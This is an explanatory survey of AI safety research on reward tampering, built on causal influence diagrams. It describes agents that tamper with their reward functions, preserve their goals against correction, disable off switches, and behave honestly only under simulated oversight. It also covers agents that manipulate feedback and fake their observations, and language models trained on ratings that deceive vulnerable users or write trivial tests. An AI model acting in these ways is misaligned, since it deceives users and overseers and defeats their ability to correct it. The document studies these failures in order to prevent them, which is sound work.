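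Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider such a penalty and conclude that it is unnecessary. A utility function that allowed only useful self-modifications, such as speeding up a program without changing its behaviour, might be hard to write. They assume instead that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe next depend on past modifications. The assumption about utility closely matches the state-based assumption, and the one about beliefs resembles the private assumption. They call the assumption about beliefs reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

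### Which reward function scores the future

In the diagrams so far, every reward uses the parameter of its own time step. The 2021 version separates the two indices and writes

$$R^k_t = R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_k)$$

for the reward that the function in force at time $k$ gives to the state at time $t$. In a three-step episode, a standard agent maximises $R^1_1 + R^2_2 + R^3_3$. An agent choosing $A_1$ could instead maximise $R^1_1 + R^1_2 + R^1_3$, scoring every future state with the function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimization.

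This relabels the diagram so that the arrows that ran from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ and $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3$ to the rewards now start at $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1$. That parameter affects every reward, but the first action comes too late to change it, so the direct tampering path $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ disappears.

In the flip-and-fetch example, a standard agent earned a total reward of 7 by flipping the rock parameter and then fetching a diamond. Under the first reward function, rocks count as −1 throughout, so the same plan scores −5 and the best plan is to fetch twice, which scores −3. These totals match the intended ones only because the first function was correct.

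The agent must be able to score states it has not visited, an ability Everitt and Hutter call query access to the reward function. In the gridworld, the designer can provide it by giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which tiles hold the parameters. According to the August 2019 version, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem and propose this solution, when designing the Gödel machine, a hypothetical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. The agent could also use its initial reward function for the whole episode, but it would then have to remember that function, and memory can change too, so the analysis is much the same.

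The relabelling removes the direct path, but another path remains when the reward function isn't private. Suppose a neighbouring robot reads the agent's parameters after the first step and delivers four diamonds if it finds that rocks count +1. If the agent flips the parameter and then fetches, the first reward function gives −3 for the first step and 2 for the second, when the goal area holds five diamonds and three rocks. The total of −1 beats the −3 for fetching twice, so the agent has a reason to flip the parameter even though it still counts every rock as a loss.

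### A reason to preserve the reward function

At the second step, the agent scores states with $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$, which may differ from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1$. If the reward parameters change mid-episode from rewarding both rocks and diamonds to rewarding only diamonds, the agent may carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out again. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent time-inconsistent and model each action as chosen by a separate agent. To choose $A_1$ well, the first agent has to predict $A_2$.

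If it correctly predicts that $A_2$ will serve the reward function in force at step 2, the diagram contains

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The first action can change the reward function that guides the agent's second action. The second action affects the final state, which the original reward function scores. This path runs through one of the agent's actions, but the rule that such paths matter only for information does not apply, because the agent chooses the two actions for different objectives. The agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its reward function.

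The flip-and-fetch example does not show this incentive, since fetching is the best second action with either sign on the rocks. A variation does. The goal area again starts with three rocks, and rocks count −1. At the first step, the agent can take a short route that delivers a diamond but crosses the rock-parameter tile, so that rocks count +1 from then on. Or it can take a long route that avoids the tile but delivers nothing in that step. At the second step, it can either fetch a diamond or push in two more rocks. The first reward function gives these totals for the second and third states:

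| First action | If the second action serves the original reward function | If the second action serves the function then in force |
|---|---|---|
| short route | fetch, total −3 | push rocks, total −6 |
| long route | fetch, total −5 | fetch, total −5 |

The right-hand column shows what actually happens. If an agent predicts this, it takes the long route, which protects its reward function but makes the delivery late.

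The August 2019 version calls this agent TI-aware, for time-inconsistency, while the 2021 version describes it as considering time-inconsistency. The agent's planning algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every combination of state and reward parameter at that step, it finds the action that scores best by that parameter. It then does the same for the step before, taking the later choices as given, and so on back to the present.

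A designer may want preservation, because it protects the reward function from accidents and attackers. But the diagram does not distinguish an accident from a correction. Suppose the reward of −1 for rocks was a programming mistake, and the short route leads past the user, who corrects it to +1. By the intended function, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 7. The agent still takes the long route, because the uncorrected function values it at −5 and the short route at −6.

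Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, and several authors have since proved versions of this. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defined an agent that modifies itself only if its current utility function predicts a strict gain, and proved that it never does. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result about all optimal policies for an agent that judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how modification will affect its later choices. If such an agent follows an optimal policy and modifies itself, its new policy will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. They point out that Hibbard's result, which shows only that an optimal non-modifying policy exists, also holds for agents that ignore the effects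 of modification.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a command for replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program judges future outcomes by the function it will have at the time, issuing the command is optimal. If it judges them by its current function and correctly predicts its later moves, it leaves the command alone, because a later version that valued every move equally would win fewer games.

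### Planning as though nothing will change

An agent can also choose $A_1$ as if it would choose every later action with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent TI-unaware in 2019, and the 2021 version describes it as ignoring time-inconsistency. The agent uses its current reward function to score the states each complete policy would produce, then takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step it does the same with whatever reward function it then has.

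In the diagram of this plan, the agent chooses $A_2$ to maximise reward under $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1$. It already knows that function, so observing $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ would not help it choose, and the analyst can cut the information link from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ to $A_2$. No path then leads from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ to any reward the agent is maximising, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ or to preserve it. This step uses all three assumptions. If the reward function is informative about transitions, observing $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ could help the agent choose $A_2$, so the link should stay. If the reward function isn't private, or rewards aren't state-based, a path still leads from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ to a reward without passing through $A_2$.

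The diagram without the link does not describe what will happen, because the agent will in fact choose $A_2$ according to $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. The analyst therefore needs one diagram of reality, which determines the outcome, and another of the agent's planning model, which determines its incentives. In the table above, the agent plans with the middle column, takes the short route expecting −3, and gets −6.

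Everitt and Hutter call the planning model the agent's belief, by which they mean whatever model the agent optimises its action against, so the agent need not be mistaken about anything. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still choose its actions by a formula that ignores self-modification. Designers can make the same choice separately for other parts of the agent, such as its predictive model.

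This agent doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't protect itself, so it will cross a parameter tile that lies on the shortest route. It may also take away the user's control without trying to influence the reward function. In a 2019 example, an agent rewarded for diamonds can start a production process that nobody will be able to stop. It can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will then try to change the agent's reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards every diamond. This incentive follows the ordinary path through the states, $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$, which the relabelling leaves in place.

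### Separate diagrams for the world and the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent using two diagrams. A learning-world diagram shows the agent acting in its real environment and recording what it observes. A planning-world diagram shows the model the agent builds from those records at each step. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. The designer can make the two worlds differ on purpose.

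In Holtman's example, a paperclip-making agent has an input terminal through which people can send it improved reward functions. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at every step. If each reward in the planning world depends on the terminal's signal at that step, the agent enters the new function. Holtman then redraws the planning world so that every reward depends on the signal at the first step, and deletes the arrows from the signal to the agent's actions. These edits correspond to relabelling the rewards and cutting the information link. The agent now gains nothing by entering the new function and would forgo 10 paperclips.

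Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a node if its expected utility in the planning world stays the same whatever the node's distribution. The paths whose absence guarantees indifference are missing only from the planning diagram. In the real world, the terminal still changes what the agent does, as it should.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that human control gets in the way of its reward and remove that control. Holtman answers a version of this objection about a stop button by distinguishing the planner, which has the reward function, from the real agent, which only carries out the planner's choice. This is a sound reply to the claim that intelligence alone would restore the incentive to remove human control, because a better planner still optimises the world that the designer specified.

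That planning world can still give the agent other reasons to interfere. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the terminal's digital signal but not to its metal, which is part of the rest of the environment and might make good paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap. The planning world also contains models of people, whose terminal has no effect there. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, these people end up attacking the agent because their terminal doesn't work, and the agent's plans against them affect its real behaviour.

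### Which learning algorithms ignore the change

Most reinforcement learning agents have no planning diagram that a designer can edit, so whether they ignore later changes depends on how they learn. The August 2019 version suggested that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, might take changes into account. It suggested that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of the best policy while following another, might ignore them.

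*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an on-policy algorithm can ignore the possibility that something else, such as a supervisor or a fault, will override the agent's chosen actions. The paper used influence diagrams to represent the problem an algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the causal structure that produces its data. Sarsa, which is on-policy, updates its estimate of an action's value using the next action. When overrides are possible, the next action could mean the one the policy would choose or the one executed. If Sarsa uses the policy's choice, it converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores overrides. If it uses the executed action, it takes future overrides into account, provided it converges. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they take every override into account.

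Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that uses the policy's own choice of action left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Evolution strategies and the other version of Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The property that makes an agent accept interruption also makes it careless about damaging itself, as with the planner that crosses parameter tiles.

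In a third environment, the agent could exploit a flaw in its task for extra reward. Before it acted for real, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Evolution strategies accounted for this oversight and learned to do the task honestly in simulation but exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, despite its low reward, because it exposed the flaw.

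These results concern how an algorithm treats later actions, not which reward function scores them. Q-learning learns from the rewards it receives, each determined by the parameter in force at the time, so a Q-learning agent in the flip-and-fetch example would still learn to flip the rock parameter.

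## User feedback and the reward model trained on it

So far the user has corrected the reward function by hand. Many systems instead train a reward function on human feedback, such as demonstrations, scores, verbal instructions or comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. If the training ends before the agent's first action, the agent cannot influence the learned reward function, and the diagram with a fixed parameter still applies. But users often notice a fault in a reward function only when the agent exploits it, so some designs let them keep giving feedback while the agent works. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that the feedback then becomes a target for the agent's optimisation.

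### From the state to the feedback to the reward

To represent this, Everitt and Hutter add a chance node $D_t$ to the August 2019 diagrams for the feedback at each step. Three relations replace the old update rule:

$$D_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*, S_t), \qquad \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t = RM(D_1, \dots, D_t), \qquad R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t).$$

Feedback depends on what the user wants and on the current state, since people react to what is in front of them and can answer only if asked. The reward model $RM$ is a procedure, such as an algorithm that fits a neural network to the feedback. It determines the value of $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$, much as the transition function determines the next state, and has no node of its own.

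The simplest drawing leaves out $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ as well and runs arrows from each piece of feedback to the reward of the same step and all later ones. The first action then reaches the second reward along

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2,$$

and the third reward through $D_2 \to R_3$. In the earlier diagram the agent changed the parameter directly. Here it changes the state of the world, and the feedback that results changes the rewards. Everitt and Hutter call the incentive to exploit this a feedback tampering incentive.

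The agent also sees the feedback, so there is an information link from $D_2$ to $A_2$. The incentive to tamper with the feedback comes from the paths that go from $D_2$ to the rewards without passing through $A_2$. The information link alone would create no such incentive, because an agent gains nothing by misinforming itself about a later action when both actions serve the same objective.

A designer can rarely remove the arrow from state to feedback. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it. Someone reads a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so a system that selects posts can influence the reader's mood and, through it, the feedback. The incentive to do so exists even if the interaction lasts only one step.

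The timing is easier to change. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, published two months before the tampering paper, let each reward depend only on earlier feedback:

$$R_t = M(S_t \mid D_1, \dots, D_{t-1}),$$

where $M$ is the reward model. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$ then disappears, but $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_3$ remains. In their diagram, feedback can also depend on the whole history of states and actions, including the latest action, which adds the path $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$. The delay therefore protects only the rewards that come too early for the feedback to reach them. In the August 2019 diagram, by contrast, feedback depends on the current state alone, so that state has to record anything the user might react to, including whom the agent has just asked.

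### Drawing the reward parameter

An appendix to the August 2019 version draws the reward parameters explicitly, which lengthens the path by one node:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2.$$

Both drawings can be correct. Everitt and colleagues describe the missing node as "marginalized out", meaning that the remaining arrows represent its effect. This works because the feedback fully determines the parameter. It would not work for the user's preferences, which influence every piece of feedback. Without that common cause, the diagram could not represent the correlation between the user's feedback at steps 1 and 2.

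Both diagrams show that the agent may have an incentive to influence $D_2$. The longer one also shows how learning the reward function differs from editing it. The arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1$ to $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ in the diagram of a hand-edited function is absent when the function is learned, because the reward model recomputes the parameter from all the feedback. If an agent overwrites the parameter at step 2 but leaves the feedback alone, the change lasts only until the reward model runs again at step 3. But a false answer in the feedback is an input to every later computation.

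The diagram also has no arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$, which amounts to assuming that the agent cannot directly change the stored parameter. An analyst who doubts this can add the arrow. The shorter diagram would have to show the same influence as an arrow from $A_1$ to $R_2$, which could equally represent an ordinary penalty for the energy an action uses.

### The expert and the fool

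In Everitt and Hutter's gridworld for this problem, the agent can ask either of two people what it should collect. The expert truthfully reports what the user wants, while the fool always answers "rock". An appendix reduces the gridworld to a problem small enough to solve by hand, in which the agent has no position. At each step, the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, try for a diamond or take a rock. Taking a rock always succeeds, but trying for a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25. The state records what happened, and the agent receives feedback only when it asks a question.

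The reward model treats the latest answer as correct, giving the agent 1 whenever it gathers the kind of stone that answer named and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. The episode begins with the expert's answer, so the agent has information about which kind the user wants before it acts.

Suppose the user wants diamonds. With two actions, the agent can try for a diamond twice. The first reward is always 0, and each attempt is worth 0.25 on average:

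$$0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.$$

Or it can ask the fool and then take a rock:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | expert | fool | rock |
| Feedback | "diamond" | "rock" | none |
| Reward parameter | diamond | rock | rock |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This plan earns 1, so a standard agent prefers it, although the user gets nothing. The agent knows what the user wants because it learned this at step 1. The fool's answer gives it no further information, since that answer would be the same whatever the user wanted.

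The fool plan is also no better than taking two rocks under any fixed standard. If rocks counted throughout, the fool plan would earn 1 and taking two rocks would earn 2. If diamonds counted throughout, both would earn 0. The fool step increases the reward only because it changes the standard.

Longer episodes make the fool more attractive. Let the agent have $n$ actions, and let each attempt at a diamond succeed with probability $p$. Trying for diamonds throughout earns $np$ on average, while asking the fool first and then taking rocks earns $n - 1$. The fool therefore pays when

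$$p < \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

By asking the fool, the agent gives up one attempt at diamonds, worth $p$, and gains $1 - p$ at every remaining step. If it asks at all, it should therefore ask immediately. Asking is never worthwhile with only one action. With two actions, it is worthwhile if attempts at diamonds succeed less than half the time, and with ten, if they succeed less than 90 per cent of the time. In a long episode, even a slight difference in difficulty between the two tasks makes asking worthwhile.

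A different reward model changes these numbers without changing the graph. If the reward model follows the majority of the answers so far and stays with the first answer in a tie, the fool has to answer twice to outvote the expert, and the threshold falls to $(n-2)/n$. Asking the fool then no longer helps the agent in the two-action episode.

A better remedy is to include who gave each answer in the reward model's input. The procedure $RM(D_1, \dots, D_t)$ receives only the answers, so it cannot treat a "rock" from the fool differently from a "rock" from the expert. A procedure that also received the states could ignore the fool's answers, and the fool plan would earn 0. In the explicit drawing, this change adds an arrow from $S_2$ to $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$, which creates another path from the first action to the reward parameter even though the agent no longer has a reason to ask the fool.

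The appendix also gives the values of the two plans for an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function. This agent scores everything by the first answer, "diamond", so the fool plan is worth 0 and the diamond plan 0.5. Two other designs give the same result, one of which ties rewards directly to the user's preferences.

### Where the agent ends

The August 2019 version treats a reward function that the agent can edit as part of the environment, but it treats the reward model as part of the agent, which is why the agent sees the user feedback.

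If the reward model is inside the agent, feedback is an observation like any other, and the agent can tamper only with its source, by choosing whom to ask, how to ask, or whether to ask at all. Altering the training code would be self-modification. If the reward model is outside the agent, the agent's actions might affect the code, the stored feedback and the trained parameter, and altering any of them for extra reward would be reward tampering. The 2019 version treats feedback tampering as a separate category, partly because of where the agent's boundary lies, while the March 2021 version treats it as one way of tampering with the reward function.

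An outside reward model could also hide the feedback from the agent, but the agent could still learn from its rewards alone that rocks earn more after a visit to the fool.

Everitt and Hutter discuss a similar choice of boundary for world models, the learned simulators that some agents use for planning. A policy trained inside such a simulator may exploit its errors and score well there while failing in reality. They argue that this does not show that the agent wants to deceive itself, because the planner and the simulator together gain nothing from the errors. The component that optimises the policy does gain from them, because the simulator is part of its environment. The explicit diagram of reward parameters is likewise drawn from the policy optimiser's point of view.

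The comparison is limited because moving the boundary outwards removes the incentive to exploit a simulator but not the incentive to exploit a reward model. A system that includes the simulator still has to earn its reward in the real environment, whereas a system that includes the reward model has no further reward outside it to expose the mistake. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$ exists wherever the boundary is drawn, and the combined system still gains by asking the fool. Everitt and Hutter also expect that an agent that exploits its world model will usually become ineffective, while an agent that has manipulated its reward model into rewarding rocks is still very good at collecting them.

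### Honest questions and leading ones

Asking the expert and asking the fool use exactly the same arrows. In both cases the action determines whom the agent asks, that person's answer becomes the feedback, and the feedback sets the reward. The difference lies in the probabilities attached to $D_2$:

$$P(D_2 = \text{rock} \mid \text{expert}, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user wants rocks} \\ 0 & \text{if the user wants diamonds,} \end{cases} \qquad P(D_2 = \text{rock} \mid \text{fool}, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*) = 1.$$

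The user's wishes affect the expert's answer but not the fool's. The diagram needs an arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ to $D_2$ to represent this effect, and the arrow stays there even when the agent asks the fool, because an ordinary causal graph cannot represent a dependence that holds only in some states.

The same applies when there is only one person to ask. "Which do you want?" and "You do want rocks, don't you?" both affect the user's reply through the state. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that receives reward indirectly when a user enters the correct password, which gives it an incentive to reveal the password while nominally asking for it.

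To separate such cases, Armstrong and colleagues use the probabilities. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can shift the expected result of the learning. For an unriggable process, the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

is the same reward function for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $R$ is the reward function learned from it. The same must hold from any point partway through. An honest answer may change what the agent believes, but the agent cannot expect it to change in a direction of its own choosing. With the fool available, the agent can move the probability of "rock" from 0 to 1 whenever it likes. Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to Everitt and Hutter's feedback tampering incentive.

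A stricter condition, *uninfluenceability*, requires that the learned reward function reflect a fact about the environment that the agent merely discovers. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine 1. The learning rule and the general causal graph stay the same throughout, and only the probabilities of the answers vary:

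| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| the same career, banker or doctor with equal probability | none | uninfluenceable |
| banker or doctor with equal probability, independently of each other | can change the answer but not its odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | decides the career | riggable |

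In the uninfluenceable case one can also redraw the graph without any path from the policy to the reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues turned the story into a small gridworld and trained agents on it with Q-learning. The money was one square from the start in one direction, and a stethoscope was one square away in the other. Each turn reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her, heard the answer and came back for the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker reward function. But the learning rule gave banking full credit only after someone had said "banker", so the agent asked even though the answer was certain and asking lowered its total by 0.4.

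An agent can gain as much reward by avoiding feedback as by asking a leading question. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, the learning rule gave each career half weight, so the money was worth 5. The agent went straight to the money and scored 4.9, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1.

With independent parents, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but the average by the mother's standard was 2.45.

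A process can pass the expectation test and still be open to abuse. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is meant to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that the learned reward function favours white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

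### Putting the difference into the graph

An analyst can sometimes show the difference by adding nodes. If the expert's and the fool's answers have separate nodes, $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ has an arrow only to the expert's, which shows that the fool's answer carries no information about the user's wishes. This is harder when the same person answers both honest and leading questions.

The post by Ward and colleagues describes manipulation as intentional and covert influence. One reader objected that "covert" is too subjective to be useful. The reader suggested drawing a boundary around each person, made up of the senses and the person's interpretation of what they convey, and defining manipulation as influence that gets past this boundary. Someone replied that this might work but doubted it would add much. Covert and ordinary information both come in through the eyes and ears, so one would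 still have to define the boundary so that only ordinary information passes through it properly, which is the same problem as before.

Because honest and leading questions share a path, cutting it removes the reason to ask either. Take ten actions, the same odds as before and no answer at the start, so that the reward model gives half credit for any stone until someone answers. The average totals are:

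| Plan | Reward the agent observes | Reward the user intends |
|---|---|---|
| take rocks throughout | 5 | 5 |
| ask the expert, then gather what the expert names | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| ask the fool, then take rocks | 9 | 4.5 |

A standard agent asks the fool, while an agent that scores the future with its current reward function and ignores later changes to that function asks nobody. The second agent values each rock at half a point, so ten rocks are worth 5, but asking any question leaves time for only nine, worth 4.5. It would accept the expert's answer if the expert volunteered it, but it has no reason to ask, even though asking the expert is the best plan for the user.

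### The same path in trained language models

Language models trained on people's ratings show behaviour much like asking the fool. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Unlike the gridworld agent, these models could not choose whom to ask, but they could choose how to treat each user, which gave them the same path from action to feedback to reward. The experiments are good evidence that training can find this path, but weaker evidence about how often real people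 would be manipulated, because the users were simulated.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote part of the standard it then had to meet. Given a programming problem in plain language, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases, which earned reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote code, which earned reward partly by passing those tests. The reward did not measure how much of the problem the tests covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Like the fool plan, this strategy first makes the standard easy to meet and then collects the reward.

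Farquhar and colleagues then trained each action to maximise only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this score without seeing the outcome. In the influence diagram, approval is a separate utility node, and the objective for the current action no longer includes the rewards of later steps. The path from the tests to the reward for the code therefore no longer affects how the model is trained to write the tests. In the two-action example, asking the fool would earn no immediate reward, while trying to find a diamond would earn 0.25, so the agent would ask only if the overseer approved of the question. The model trained this way scored lower than the ordinary model on the tests it wrote itself, but much higher on the separate tests.

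The protection depends on how the overseer determines the score. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, two-step exploits could return. Even when approval does not depend on outcomes, the action has a path to the approval node, and the agent can gain by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

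## What the reward function sees

In every diagram so far, the reward function scores the true state $S_t$. This works in a gridworld because the program that computes the reward also runs the grid. A real robot's reward program receives only a camera image or a GPS position. An agent that can change what the image shows can get reward for diamonds that are not there, even if nobody has tampered with the reward function or the feedback that trained it.

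### Observations as nodes

The standard model of an agent with a limited view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. States and transitions work as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Since one observation may omit what an earlier one showed, the agent's policy can use the whole history of observations and actions. Everitt and Hutter use POMDPs mainly to represent limits on the information available to the reward function, rather than the usual limits on what the agent can observe.

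The observation $O_t$ therefore becomes a node of its own, the reward input. In the August 2019 version the reward depends on the current observation. The March 2021 version allows it to depend on the full history:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t).$$

To represent an agent that can interfere with the input, both versions split the state, as they did for the reward function. One part, the observation function $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t$, determines how the rest appears in the observation. The rest keeps the name $S_t$:

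$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t).$$

The first action can now reach the second reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent can push a diamond into the goal area, which the camera records, or it can leave the stones where they are and change how the camera shows them. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

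Scoring the future with the current reward function leaves the second path, $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to R^1_2$, in place, because the reward $R(O_2; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1)$ uses the old parameter but the new observation.

### Fake diamonds

The March 2021 version adds this kind of tampering to the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent and the reward function see only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile puts a fake diamond over one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to another special tile puts a fake rock over one. The fakes move with the agent, so Everitt and Hutter compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes over parts of its camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

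The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. A constructed example shows what the user loses as a result. Suppose the episode lasts 30 steps, the goal area is large enough to fill the view, and the map has one diamond, which the agent can deliver at step 4. If the agent collects four fakes first, it reaches the goal area at step 14. If it delivers the diamond and then collects the fakes, it returns to the goal area at step 20.

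| Plan | Observed total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|
| deliver the diamond | 27 | 27 |
| collect four fakes, then look at the goal area | 68 | 0 |
| deliver the diamond, then collect four fakes | 60 | 27 |

A standard agent follows the second plan and leaves the diamond where it is. It would have delivered the diamond if the episode had lasted 16 steps or fewer, because the fakes would have arrived too late to be worthwhile. Once the fakes cover the view, real diamonds add nothing to the observed reward.

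### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that controls its own inputs is older than these diagrams. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes several idealised agents with access to a "delusion box". The box sits between the environment and the agent, and applies a function $d$ to each observation before the agent receives it. At first $d$ changes nothing, but each of the agent's actions includes a program that sets $d$.

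They considered four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning | the reward in its observations | sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a fixed goal | produces those observations |
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its inputs | produces a predictable sequence |
| knowledge-seeking | learning about its environment | avoids constant use |

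The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns little from inputs it has programmed itself, and those inputs hide the more complex environment.

The reinforcement learning agent does not even need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if there is a box but it does not use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

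$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent will use the box once it is two-thirds sure of it. If honest work earns 90 per cent of the maximum, the agent may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent is the closest match to the gridworld, because it applies a fixed function to observations it can fake. The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can overwrite the reward without faking a function's input. Everitt and Hutter's version of the example puts the box around both the agent and its reward function, which gives the agent control over the function's input. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the box. That fits the diagram, in which current-RF optimization leaves the path through the observation function open.

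### One observation or two

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent can use the delusion box to change its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it still sees the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the world's output with their own, so they can no longer see the world. Losing real observations becomes a serious problem when the environment can alter or delete an agent's code. A goal-seeking agent may then need those observations to stay out of danger, and it may look for a safe place before using the box.

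An influence diagram represents this difference by the number of observation nodes. By default, Everitt and Hutter give the agent and the reward function the same observation, as if they shared a camera. The node $O_2$ then has an arrow to $R_2$ and an information link to $A_2$:

$$O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad O_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to O_3 \to R_3.$$

The direct arrow gives the agent a reason to fake the observation. The longer path only gives it a reason to keep the observation informative, because that path runs through the agent's action. In the August 2019 gridworld, the agent sees its own tile and the eight around it, so if it covers all nine with fake diamonds, it can no longer see where it is going.

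The protection is weak because the agent can gather the information it needs before it tampers with its observations. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent in that gridworld should scout and memorise the route to the goal area before covering the camera. Sharing observations also gives no protection at the end of an episode. In a three-step diagram, no action follows $O_3$, so the agent loses nothing by making it false.

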